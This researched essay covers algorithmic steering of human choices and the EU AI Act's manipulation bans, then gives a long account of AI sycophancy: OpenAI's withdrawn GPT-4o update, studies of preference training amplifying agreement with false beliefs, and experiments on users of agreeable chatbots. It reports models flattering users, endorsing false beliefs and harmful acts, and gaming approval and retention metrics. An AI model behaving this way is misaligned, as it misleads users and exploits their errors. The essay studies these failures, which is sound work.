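*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) distinguishes steering people by qualitative principles, such as "first impressions count", from steering them by quantitative models, which it calls *choice engineering*. The paper simulates the choice task with 100 picks and 25 rewards assigned to each side. The simulated person follows Q-learning, a simple model in which people estimate each option's payoff from experience and more often pick the one that looks better. Dan and Loewenstein tried reward schedules designed for this model and for CATIE, a rival model of human choice.

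| Basis of the schedule | Target picks, schedule fixed in advance | Target picks, schedule adjusted after each pick |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (the correct model) | 64% | 70% |
| CATIE (the wrong model) | 53% | 52% |
| No model; target's rewards come first | 55% | not tested |

A schedule built on the wrong model did slightly worse than the simple rule of thumb. Dezfouli and colleagues found something similar when they tested two adversaries on a network fitted to human data. The adversary built for human players got the network to pick the target option 76% of the time, while one trained to steer Q-learning got only 58%.

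Dan and Loewenstein, with Ori Plonsky, then ran a competition in which researchers submitted schedules and 3,521 people played against them. The most effective entry, RaCaS, used no fitted model. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem based it on a guess that people like regularity even when it earns them nothing (*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, 2025). RaCaS at first rewarded every second pick of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. If a player tried the other side, the pattern stopped until they came back. The program placed the other side's rewards when the player was likely to be following the pattern, or left them until the end.

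RaCaS drew 69.8% of picks from its 262 players, almost the same share as Dezfouli and colleagues achieved with a trained network. The players were different, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that a good guess about a stable error can work as well as a fitted model. RaCaS also beat the best fixed schedule by about five percentage points, but it had the advantage of being able to react to every pick, so this result doesn't show whether intuition or modelling steers people better.

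The players were trying to earn as much as they could, so their preference was a mistake by their own standard. They collected about 25 rewards on average, no more than random picking would have earned. Those who split their picks fairly evenly collected 28, and the rest collected 24.6. Players didn't learn from experience that they were making a mistake, because they rarely tried the other side and often found nothing when they did. A program scored on target picks has no incentive to correct the mistake either, because its score would fall from about 70 to 50 if players realized that the two sides were equally good and split their picks evenly.

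Everyday nudges appear to be much weaker. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that puts their average effect at 0.04 standard deviations after adjusting for publication bias, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. But RaCaS controlled 100 consecutive payoffs in a very simple task. Neither figure is a good guide to what an algorithm could do on a shopping site, where it has less control over rewards but many more users to learn from.

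### A tutor that teaches planning

In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) used similar tools to correct a stable error, planning only a step or two ahead. Participants moved a spider from the centre of a web to a corner in three steps. Each location held a gain or a loss, hidden until the participant paid $1 to reveal it. The values ranged from −4 to +4 at the first step and from −8 to +8 at the second. At the last step they were −48, −24, +24 or +48.

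The best strategy is to look at the corners first, because a path with a better corner is never worse overall. The first two steps can make one path better than another by at most 24, and two corners with different values differ by at least 24. The researchers' algorithm found that someone who uncovers a +48 should go there without checking anything along the way.

Because people had to click to get information, the tutor could follow their planning as well as their final choice. It gave each click a loss:

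loss = value of the best available click − value of the click made

The value of a click is the payoff the participant can expect if they plan as well as possible after it, minus the cost of that click and any later ones. After a participant made a poor click or moved the spider too early, the tutor made them wait and highlighted what they should have clicked instead.

Everyone then took a test without the tutor, scored on a scale where 0 is a random path and 100 is the best possible strategy. People who had practised with the tutor scored 94.4, and people who had practised alone scored 77.0. A third group, whose feedback covered only their moves ("You should have gone left"), scored 73.5, so telling people the right move didn't help them find it later. The tutored group looked at a corner first in 97.7% of test rounds, compared with 66.1% for those who had practised alone.

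The skill also carried over to a harder problem, planning a flight route in five steps. People taught by the tutor scored 74.6, while the other two groups scored about 57. In another experiment, the benefit remained a day later, though a day is a short test of whether a planning habit lasts.

The adversary scores a point each time the person makes the target choice, whether or not the person understands the task. The tutor's feedback, by contrast, depends on how the person decides, and the researchers evaluated the tutor with an outcome measure based on the decisions people made after it was removed. A tutor scored only on the choices people make while it is running could do very well by pointing to the right click every time, even if no one learned anything.

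Their methods are more similar. Both use rewards or penalties to shape behaviour, and both rely on a theory of how people learn from them. In a later experiment, Callaway and colleagues found that the emotional side of the tutor's feedback mattered more than the information in it. The tutor also needed a correct standard for good planning, which the adversary did not. The researchers had one because they designed the web and knew what its corners were worth. They had to build a separate tutor for an environment where near and distant rewards matter equally.

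A good habit can become a weakness in a different environment. Someone who always checks the end of a path and ignores the middle is also predictable, and an adversary able to hide a loss of 100 at the second step could exploit that. A boost protects people better if it also shows them when the rule it teaches stops working.

### Should an algorithm offset a bias or remove it?

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) argues for "choice engines", AI systems that help consumers choose. He says they could make up for missing information and for biases that harm people's future selves. Because consumers care about different things, he insists that the engines leave them a high degree of freedom to choose.

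Suppose a shopper compares two fridges. The first costs $600 and uses $120 of electricity a year, and the second costs $800 and uses $70. Over ten years, the first costs $1,800 in total and the second $1,500. A short-sighted shopper buys the first. A choice engine could put the second at the top of the list, or show both ten-year totals, and the shopper would save $300 without having to study anything. Few people want a course on household energy before they buy a fridge, and they may not buy another for ten years. Callaway and colleagues also note that teaching people logic, probability and expected utility has had limited success in improving their decisions.

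People can choose such help in advance. In Save More Tomorrow, a pension programme designed by the economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, workers agree to save part of their future pay rises. The programme uses their short-sightedness, without correcting it, to serve a goal they set themselves. An algorithm could offer similar arrangements to far more people and fit them to each person's plans.

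The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff, who defend boosts, object that others can still exploit a bias left in place. The fridge buyer may next shop for a printer on a site with no choice engine, where the cheapest model needs the most expensive ink. The designer of that page can profit from the same short-sightedness, as other firms profit from their customers' mistakes. A shopper who has learned to ask what a product costs to run is protected on both sites. The objection is stronger against learning algorithms than against human designers, since the competition and the trust game both suggest that a steering program can quickly find and use a weakness.

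Sunstein accepts part of this. He warns that self-interested actors might use choice engines to exploit people's biases and that the engines might themselves be manipulative or biased, and he wants legal safeguards. A critical response, the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, objects that the engine's "greatest danger is that it works". It says Sunstein's newer work rests on the idea that liberals have defended free choice because the chooser knows best, and that AI weakens this defence if it knows better. An engine that is usually right would also give people less practice at choosing for themselves.

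The choice engine looks better for a rare and complicated purchase, because the shopper would have little chance to use a new skill, while the boost looks better for choices that people make every week with many different sellers. In either case, if the developer scores the engine on how often people accept its suggestions or come back, a shopper who learns to manage without it lowers its score. Scoring the quality of the purchases would reward good advice, but not teaching. To reward teaching, the developer would have to test shoppers on choices they make without the engine, as Callaway and colleagues did with their tutor.

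### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's guidelines list four conditions and in effect treat the causal link as a fifth.

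Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities and distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. EPR, a European network of disability services, explains that the ban applies only to vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It therefore doesn't cover exploiting biases that most adults share, such as overconfidence and short-sightedness.

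Such a bias can still come under Article 5(1)(a). Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a law-firm blog's summary, lists exploiting cognitive biases among the manipulative techniques the guidelines cover. But the other conditions narrow the ban considerably. RaCaS cost its players a few cents, which is far below significant harm. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* also place lawful persuasion outside the ban. A system that only leaves an error alone would probably fall outside it too, because it uses no technique to distort anyone's behaviour.

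It is less clear whether someone has to intend the harm. Privacy World reads the guidelines as requiring intent from the system's provider or user. The Act's own explanatory text, in the European Commission's *Recital 29*, refers to systems with "the objective to or the effect of" materially distorting behaviour. The difference matters for learning algorithms because they can exploit a bias that their developers never considered. The Act's wording favours the broader reading, which doesn't require intent, although the word "purposefully" leaves some room for argument.

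These bans have applied since 2 February 2025 (Inside Privacy, *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to add two more prohibitions to Article 5, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They took effect on 2 December 2026 and concern AI-generated sexual images rather than steering: intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to manipulation under Article 5(1)(a) and (b).

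## Preference training and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that chief executive Sam Altman admitted the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

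OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April 2025 and reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May. It was more detailed and reported that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

### What OpenAI changed, tested and withdrew

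OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight of each signal helps determine how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. It calls this an early assessment. Neither account reports an experiment that removed only the ratings signal, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

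Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model on prepared material such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, and some said it felt slightly off. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

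OpenAI weighed good numbers against a few people's unfavorable impressions and released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied heavily on approval scores from thumbs-up clicks, which training had also rewarded.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

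The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of the investigation, cites four employees who described the user trial in more detail. OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions. Users preferred the answers of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's summary of the investigation adds that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style.

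In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Return rates cover a longer period than a thumbs-up does, but HH did better on them too. As with video feeds, people may return to a product that does not correct their errors. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

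### Early evidence that ratings reward agreement

Researchers had described the problem well before the update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

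To find out whether human ratings encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers in which crowdworkers had already marked the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

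In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The endorsing answers were unusually persuasive because a reward model had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

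Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to someone else's question and could not look anything up, so some of their mistakes probably came from not knowing which answer was right rather than from wanting the user to be flattered.

Training had mixed effects. When the Claude 2 reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers endorsed users' wrong suggestions less often than before. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model increasingly gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes. Some sycophancy was already present before that stage, so ratings can't be its only source.

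### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. They compare the trained model with the base model, the version it started from. If training finds the best possible balance between earning reward and staying close to the base model, the new chance of giving a particular answer y is

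new chance of y = base chance of y × exp(β × reward of y) / Z

The number β (beta) describes how strongly training favors high-reward answers. Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this model, training therefore makes high-reward answers more common and low-reward ones rarer, but it doesn't add answers that the base model could never give.

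Now take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The first theorem is

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance is positive if agreeing answers have larger weights on average than correcting ones. Since Z is always positive, agreement rises exactly when that covariance is positive.

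In an invented example, the base model agrees with a user's false belief 40% of the time. The reward is 1.0 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting the user, and β is 2.

| Answer | Base chance | Reward | Weight, exp(2 × reward) | Base chance × weight | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 40% | 1.0 | 7.39 | 2.96 | 64% |
| Corrects | 60% | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.63 | 36% |

The reward tilt of 0.5 raises agreement from 40% to about 64%. The size of the increase depends on β, which sets how strongly training optimizes for reward. With the same rewards, agreement would reach 52% at β = 1 and 83% at β = 4.

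The effect of training also depends on the base model. If the base model agreed only 1% of the time, the same training at β = 2 would raise this to just 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little agreement to amplify when the base model reliably keeps to correct answers.

Answers of the same kind can earn different rewards, and a few exceptional ones can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while nine in ten corrections earn 0 and the tenth, an excellent one, earns 5. Corrections then average only 0.5, and gentle training (β = 0.2) raises agreement slightly, from 40% to 41%. At β = 1, the excellent corrections outweigh the rest and agreement falls to about 10%. Rare flattering answers with very high rewards could have the opposite effect. The difference in average reward therefore reliably predicts whether agreement will rise or fall only when training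 is gentle.

### From raters' choices to reward tilt

The reward model learns its bias toward agreement from human comparisons of answers. Shapira and colleagues show that the relevant comparisons are mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Comparing two answers that both agree with the user teaches the reward model which is better written, but not whether agreement is better than correction.

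Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference in reward within each mixed pair is the log-odds that a rater picks the agreeing answer. If the formula fits the raters' choices, the average of these differences has the same sign as the tilt. In the example above, if raters chose the agreeing answer only 56% of the time, the tilt would be about 0.24, which would still raise agreement from 40% to 52%.

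Counting wins can mislead, because a lopsided loss affects the average log-odds more than a narrow win does. If nine in ten agreeing answers each beat the correction 60% of the time and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, raters choose agreement in about 54% of comparisons. The average log-odds is still slightly negative, so the reward model would favour correction.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception and choose the answer they believe. If the second reason matters much, the bias towards agreement should be largest when people rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it. Users who give a thumbs-up on ChatGPT are rating answers to their own prompts.

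The same arithmetic shows how an update like OpenAI's could tip a model towards agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a primary reward signal scores correction 0.4 above agreement, while a user-rating signal scores agreement 0.8 above correction. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the combined tilt is −0.16, and training at β = 2 lowers agreement from 40% to 33%. If its weight falls to 60% and both signals stay the same, the tilt becomes +0.08, and training instead raises agreement from 40% to 44%.

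### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. During training, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above the base model's level is

penalty = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

or zero if the result is negative. In the worked example, the ratio of the weights is 7.39/2.72, or about 2.72, so the penalty is ½ × 1 = 0.5. Agreement now earns the same as correction, and the trained model agrees 40% of the time, just as the base model did. Among all models that meet this limit, the penalized one is provably the closest to what ordinary preference training would have produced, so it should keep as much as possible of whatever else the ratings taught.

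This penalty stops training from making a stable error more rewarding, but it doesn't reward correction beyond the base model's level. The model in the example still endorses the false belief 40% of the time. A developer who wanted more correction could set a larger penalty, such as 1.0, which would reduce agreement to about 20%.

Two practical problems are harder. First, the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement. People often imply their beliefs rather than state them, and an answer can endorse a belief by what it leaves out. Training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. Second, the developer has to know which beliefs are false, because penalizing agreement with true beliefs would discourage the model from telling users they were right. Quiz questions come with an answer key, but nobody knows whether a café will succeed when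 the chatbot replies.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar agreement signal from the reward used to choose the best of several answers. No one has tested how much such a penalty would reduce the other benefits of preference training in practice.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreeing with a user above correcting them. They used factual quiz questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, and publicly available reward models scored all 128. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

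They then divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt and had a model write several answers to each, keeping the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers produced more sycophancy where the tilt was positive and less where it was negative. This is close to what the theory guarantees, since reward scores both define the tilt and determine which answer is kept. But the researchers had measured the tilt on answers from a different model, so it evidently carries over from one model's answers to another's.

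The reward models scored correcting answers above agreeing ones on most prompts, so preference training can reduce sycophancy on many questions while increasing it on others. The net effect depends on which questions people ask and how evenly the base model's answers to each are split between agreeing and correcting. In this test, the model was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it. However, the agreeing and correcting answers were written for the test, and the theory assumes unlimited rating data and perfect training.

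*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness with a stricter test. The researchers examined five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, and kept only questions on which each model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases, with the benchmark leader at 31%. The researchers tried to remove the bias by deleting the direction in each model's internal activity that tracked agreement, but they could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

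### How much of the tilt comes from people?

Human ratings may contain less bias than this account suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons to see whether the more agreeable answer won. In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in two collections and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was justified, because it often appeared where the user was right.

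Raters' preference for agreeable answers to mistaken users varied across the collections. When the mistaken claim was about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots. The gap was 3 points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers imagine that they wrote the request, and slightly negative in Community Alignment, which samples raters in five countries to study diverse values. This pattern fits the conjecture that people are most biased when judging answers to their own questions, though the collections also differ in their topics and instructions. Across all topics, the gap was slightly larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena, which fits the conjecture less well.

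Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that raters generally like flattery and so teach it to models. However, they didn't train any models on the ratings, and training can amplify a weak preference enough to matter. Even justified agreement could cause trouble if a reward model learns to score agreement highly in general.

Developers also use language models in place of human raters, which could avoid human bias but may add bias of its own. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested pairs of answers that differed mainly in how much they flattered and agreed with the user. People and reward models trained on preference data both chose the more sycophantic answer about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

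The instructions given to such judges can also reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony included rewarding answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model separately under 20 sets of rules for agreeable values and 20 sets for the opposite values. Models trained on the agreeable values endorsed claims they should have challenged 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap was small, even though the researchers picked values likely to show it, but it grew steadily during training. Values picked at random produced gaps in both directions.

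### Is some sycophancy ordinary updating?

A rival explanation is that chatbots agree with users partly because they treat what users tell them as evidence. A good assistant should sometimes change its answer given new information, and a user's opinion is weak evidence that the opinion is true. On this view, the assistant errs by giving that evidence too much weight.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this with multiple-choice questions and four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They added a claim supporting a wrong answer and varied its source. The models often adopted the claim even when it didn't come from the user, and did so more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the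 source's.

The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference, which is hard to explain if the models agree in order to please whoever is reading. A habit of agreeing, left by training on approval, would better explain the result because it could persist without an audience. The experiment is therefore evidence against the models deliberately seeking approval, but not against the reward-tilt account, which doesn't require that intent. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, which reward tilt could explain.

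Sycophancy and the willingness to accept correct information depend partly on the same weights. In two small open models, setting 1,000 of several billion weights to zero reduced sycophancy and left general abilities mostly intact, but it also made the models less willing to accept correct information from reliable sources. The researchers found no consistent link between these weights and excessive praise of a user's work or validation of their personal views. Updating on what a user says may therefore be a better explanation for a model giving in on a quiz question than for GPT-4o's excessive praise.

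### How newer models fare

The same study shows why a low sycophancy score can be misleading. In a comparison where half of the suggested answers were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But Opus 5 also adopted suggestions from a trustworthy source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructing a model not to be sycophantic similarly made it less responsive to good sources as well as to users.

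A developer who rewards a model only for resisting users may therefore get a stubborn one. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad recommend measuring both behaviours. A score that rewarded correction would count the false suggestions a model rejects and the well-supported ones it accepts, so a model that always agreed or always refused could not score well.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared a wider range of models, testing 14 from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta on nearly 3,300 messages written to invite agreement. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, and the laboratories have since released successors to all 14. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. Current training methods can therefore produce models with little sycophancy, but a widely used model can still be very sycophantic.

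Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by about 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had also noticed that ChatGPT's memory sometimes worsened sycophancy, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Without any profile, models wrongly agreed 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% for users who seemed open to it.

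## Experiments on people who talked to agreeable chatbots

Several recent experiments have tested whether sycophantic chatbots influence users and whether users like them. Sycophancy would matter little if users ignored it, and developers would have no reason to train for it if users disliked it. Researchers gave people chatbots that agreed with them to different degrees, then measured what the people believed or did afterwards and, in most cases, how they rated the chatbot.

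### Why agreement misleads even a rational learner

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, begin with an imaginary learner who makes no reasoning errors. The learner gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The learner tells a chatbot which hypothesis they favour and gets an example in return. An unbiased chatbot draws its example from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one draws an example from the world as it would be if the learner's hypothesis were true, which the learner treats as ordinary evidence.

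Suppose a hidden rule generates sets of three numbers. The true rule is broad and allows any three even numbers. The learner also considers a narrow rule, under which the numbers must be even and rise by two each time, as in 2-4-6. Using invented probabilities, we assume that half of the sets from the broad rule also rise by two each time, and that the learner starts out 60% confident in the narrow rule.

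If the learner states the narrow rule, the sycophantic chatbot offers 8-10-12. That example is twice as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, so the learner's confidence in the narrow rule rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%. Two more examples like it raise that confidence to 92%. The chatbot has not lied, since 8-10-12 does fit the true rule. Half the time, an unbiased chatbot would have offered an example like 14-2-40, which rules out the narrow rule. After three unbiased examples, average confidence in the narrow rule would be about 12%.

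Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. If learners state each hypothesis as often as their own probabilities imply, then

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Here h is any hypothesis, d₀ is the learner's initial evidence, and d₁ is the sycophantic chatbot's example. The average covers all the hypotheses a learner might state and all the examples the chatbot might give in response. In the invented case, the 60% of learners who state the narrow rule become 75% confident in it. Of the 40% who state the broad rule, half get an example that rises by two and also become 75% confident in the narrow rule, while the other half drop to zero. Average confidence in the narrow rule is therefore 0.8 × 75% = 60%, the same as at the start. Most of these learners are now more confident in the wrong rule, and as a group they are no closer to the right one. The chatbot chose its example based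 on the learner's guess, so the example contains no new information about the true rule.

The argument depends on the learner being unaware of what the chatbot is doing, but awareness may not be enough to protect the learner. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but is unsure how much. If the chatbot agrees with nearly everything, this user soon notices and stops trusting it. A less sycophantic chatbot is harder to detect and can still lead the user into a false belief.

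### The rule-discovery experiment

Real learners also tend to test an idea by looking for cases that fit it, which makes matters worse. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule the numbers followed. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up", tried 8-10-12, were told that it fit, and took this as confirmation, although the actual rule was only that the numbers increase.

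Batista and Griffiths ran a version of this task with 557 people and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants first saw 2-4-6, stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The chatbot then gave them a new set of numbers, and they stated and rated a rule again, for three rounds in all. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its examples.

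| Chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to break the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Although the default chatbot had no instruction to agree with anyone, people who used it found the rule about as rarely as people who used the one built to confirm. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default. That gap and the confidence gaps are large and statistically well supported. The differences among the lower discovery rates are less certain. There was no clear difference between confirming and disconfirming examples, and the default did only narrowly worse than the disconfirming ones.

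Random examples beat examples chosen to prove the user wrong, possibly because an example can disprove a guess and still resemble it. If the user guesses "increases by two", the disconfirming chatbot might offer 2-8-14, which still goes up in equal steps and could lead the user to another rule that is too narrow.

A fifth group talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their thinking and make them feel intelligent. Of this group, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the default chatbot. Praise seems to have mattered less here than the choice of examples. The result also makes it less certain that the default chatbot's responses were aimed at pleasing users. Batista and Griffiths list training on ratings as one possible cause, but the model may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it.

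In the group given random examples, 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. This difference could bias the results, but probably not by enough to overturn them. If the same share of the random-example group was missing from the discovery figures, and every missing person would have failed, the group's success rate would still be about 25%. If every missing person's confidence had risen by 100 points, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 32 points.

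Because of the dropout, a company that scored chatbots by how many users finish a session would have picked the confirming chatbot over the one that taught users the most. Batista and Griffiths did not ask people to rate the chatbot.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both belief and approval. They first compared 11 language models with people. On general requests for advice, human answers endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, apparently meaning percentage points, which would put it near 87%. The comparison excludes replies that took no clear side, which made up about 70% of a typical model's replies.

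They also used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models affirmed the writer's actions 51% of the time. A third set contained statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models affirmed those acts 47% of the time. The models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026.

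Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such replies affect the people who read them. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to put things right, for example by apologizing.

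After the live chats, people whose chatbot had agreed with them felt about 1.0 points more in the right and were about 0.5 points less willing to make amends. The imagined conflicts produced larger effects. After a disapproving reply, 75% of participants' messages to the other person included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after an agreeing reply.

People also rated the agreeing chatbot higher. In the live chats, it scored higher by about 0.5 points for quality, slightly less for trust, and 0.6 for willingness to use it again. Stanford (2026) reports that participants considered the two kinds of AI equally objective. The agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, but this omission is easy to miss.

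This appears to be a case of an approval score that favours preserving an error, but there are two complications. The first is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often read them as agreement. The experiments therefore can't show whether agreement made people more certain or disapproval made them less certain. Still, comparing agreement with disapproval is what matters for a developer deciding whether to reward correction.

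The second is more serious. In the imagined conflicts, a crowd had already judged the participant's side to be wrong, which gives at least a rough standard of error, but nobody knew who was at fault in the real ones. Some of those 800 people had presumably behaved well, and a chatbot that talked them into apologizing did not correct anything. Rewarding a chatbot for making users more willing to apologize would teach it to side against them, which is no more accurate than always siding with them.

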